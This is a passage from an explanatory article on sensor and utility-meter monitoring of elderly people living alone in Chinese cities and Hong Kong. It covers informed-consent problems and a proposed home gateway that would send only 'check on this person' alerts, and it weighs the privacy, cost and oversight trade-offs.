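Deng Yong, a health-law specialist at Beijing University of Chinese Medicine, told them that informed consent is hard to put into practice in elderly care generally. Many older people have little experience with digital systems, and China still lacks clear rules on who may exercise data rights for those who have lost some or all of their abilities. The city of Xiamen has installed radar in a 78-year-old man's living room and by his bed. CCTV News reports that his family agreed, but doesn't mention whether he did. The radar presumably also detects his wife, who lives with him.

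### A meter that sends only "check on this person"

Alerts can go to people other than officials. In a Hong Kong pilot described in The Standard's *Towngas FTU launch smart gas monitoring pilot for elderly*, the resident and her carers get a text message after two days without gas use. She can reply to her carers before anyone visits, but the gas company still tracks her use.

Local processing could remove that part as well. Hefei's door rule needs only a timer that restarts whenever the door opens and sends a message at 24 and 48 hours. For water, a home gateway could read the meter every hour and store the last 90 days of readings, only 2,160 numbers. It could find the longest normal gap between uses, add a few hours and treat any longer gap as a warning. The gateway would send the utility a total for billing and the care service a message saying "check on this person".

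The gateway could first ring in the home and give the resident 15 minutes to press a button. An "away" switch could suspend the alerts without revealing where she was or that she had gone. If she forgot to use it, staff would still phone and would probably learn that she was away. A daily message at a fixed time would confirm that the equipment was working.

Community workers in Hefei apparently used to check residents' curtains for a sign that all was well, under what officials call the "curtain agreement". Residents controlled the signal, and nobody needed to store it. The city turned to sensors partly because workers couldn't see the curtains of people on high floors.

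Officials would lose some useful information under the local design. Guangzhou's staff would not have known to warn the family about a leak if the alert had said only "check on this person", although a second fixed message, "water running", would solve that. Staff could no longer look up a resident's water use when a neighbour was worried about her. After a death the system had missed, investigators would have to recover the record from the gateway to find out why. The utilities would lose the readings they use to improve the models across many homes. Staff could, however, send the result of each check to the gateway so that it could adjust its own limit.

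Cost is a bigger obstacle. Guangzhou can expand cheaply because it starts in neighbourhoods that already have smart meters and uses staff who already visit older people. A local version would need new meter software or a gateway in every home, and someone to repair it. The city could at least start by requiring the next generation of meters to run the rule themselves and send hourly readings only when a resident has agreed.
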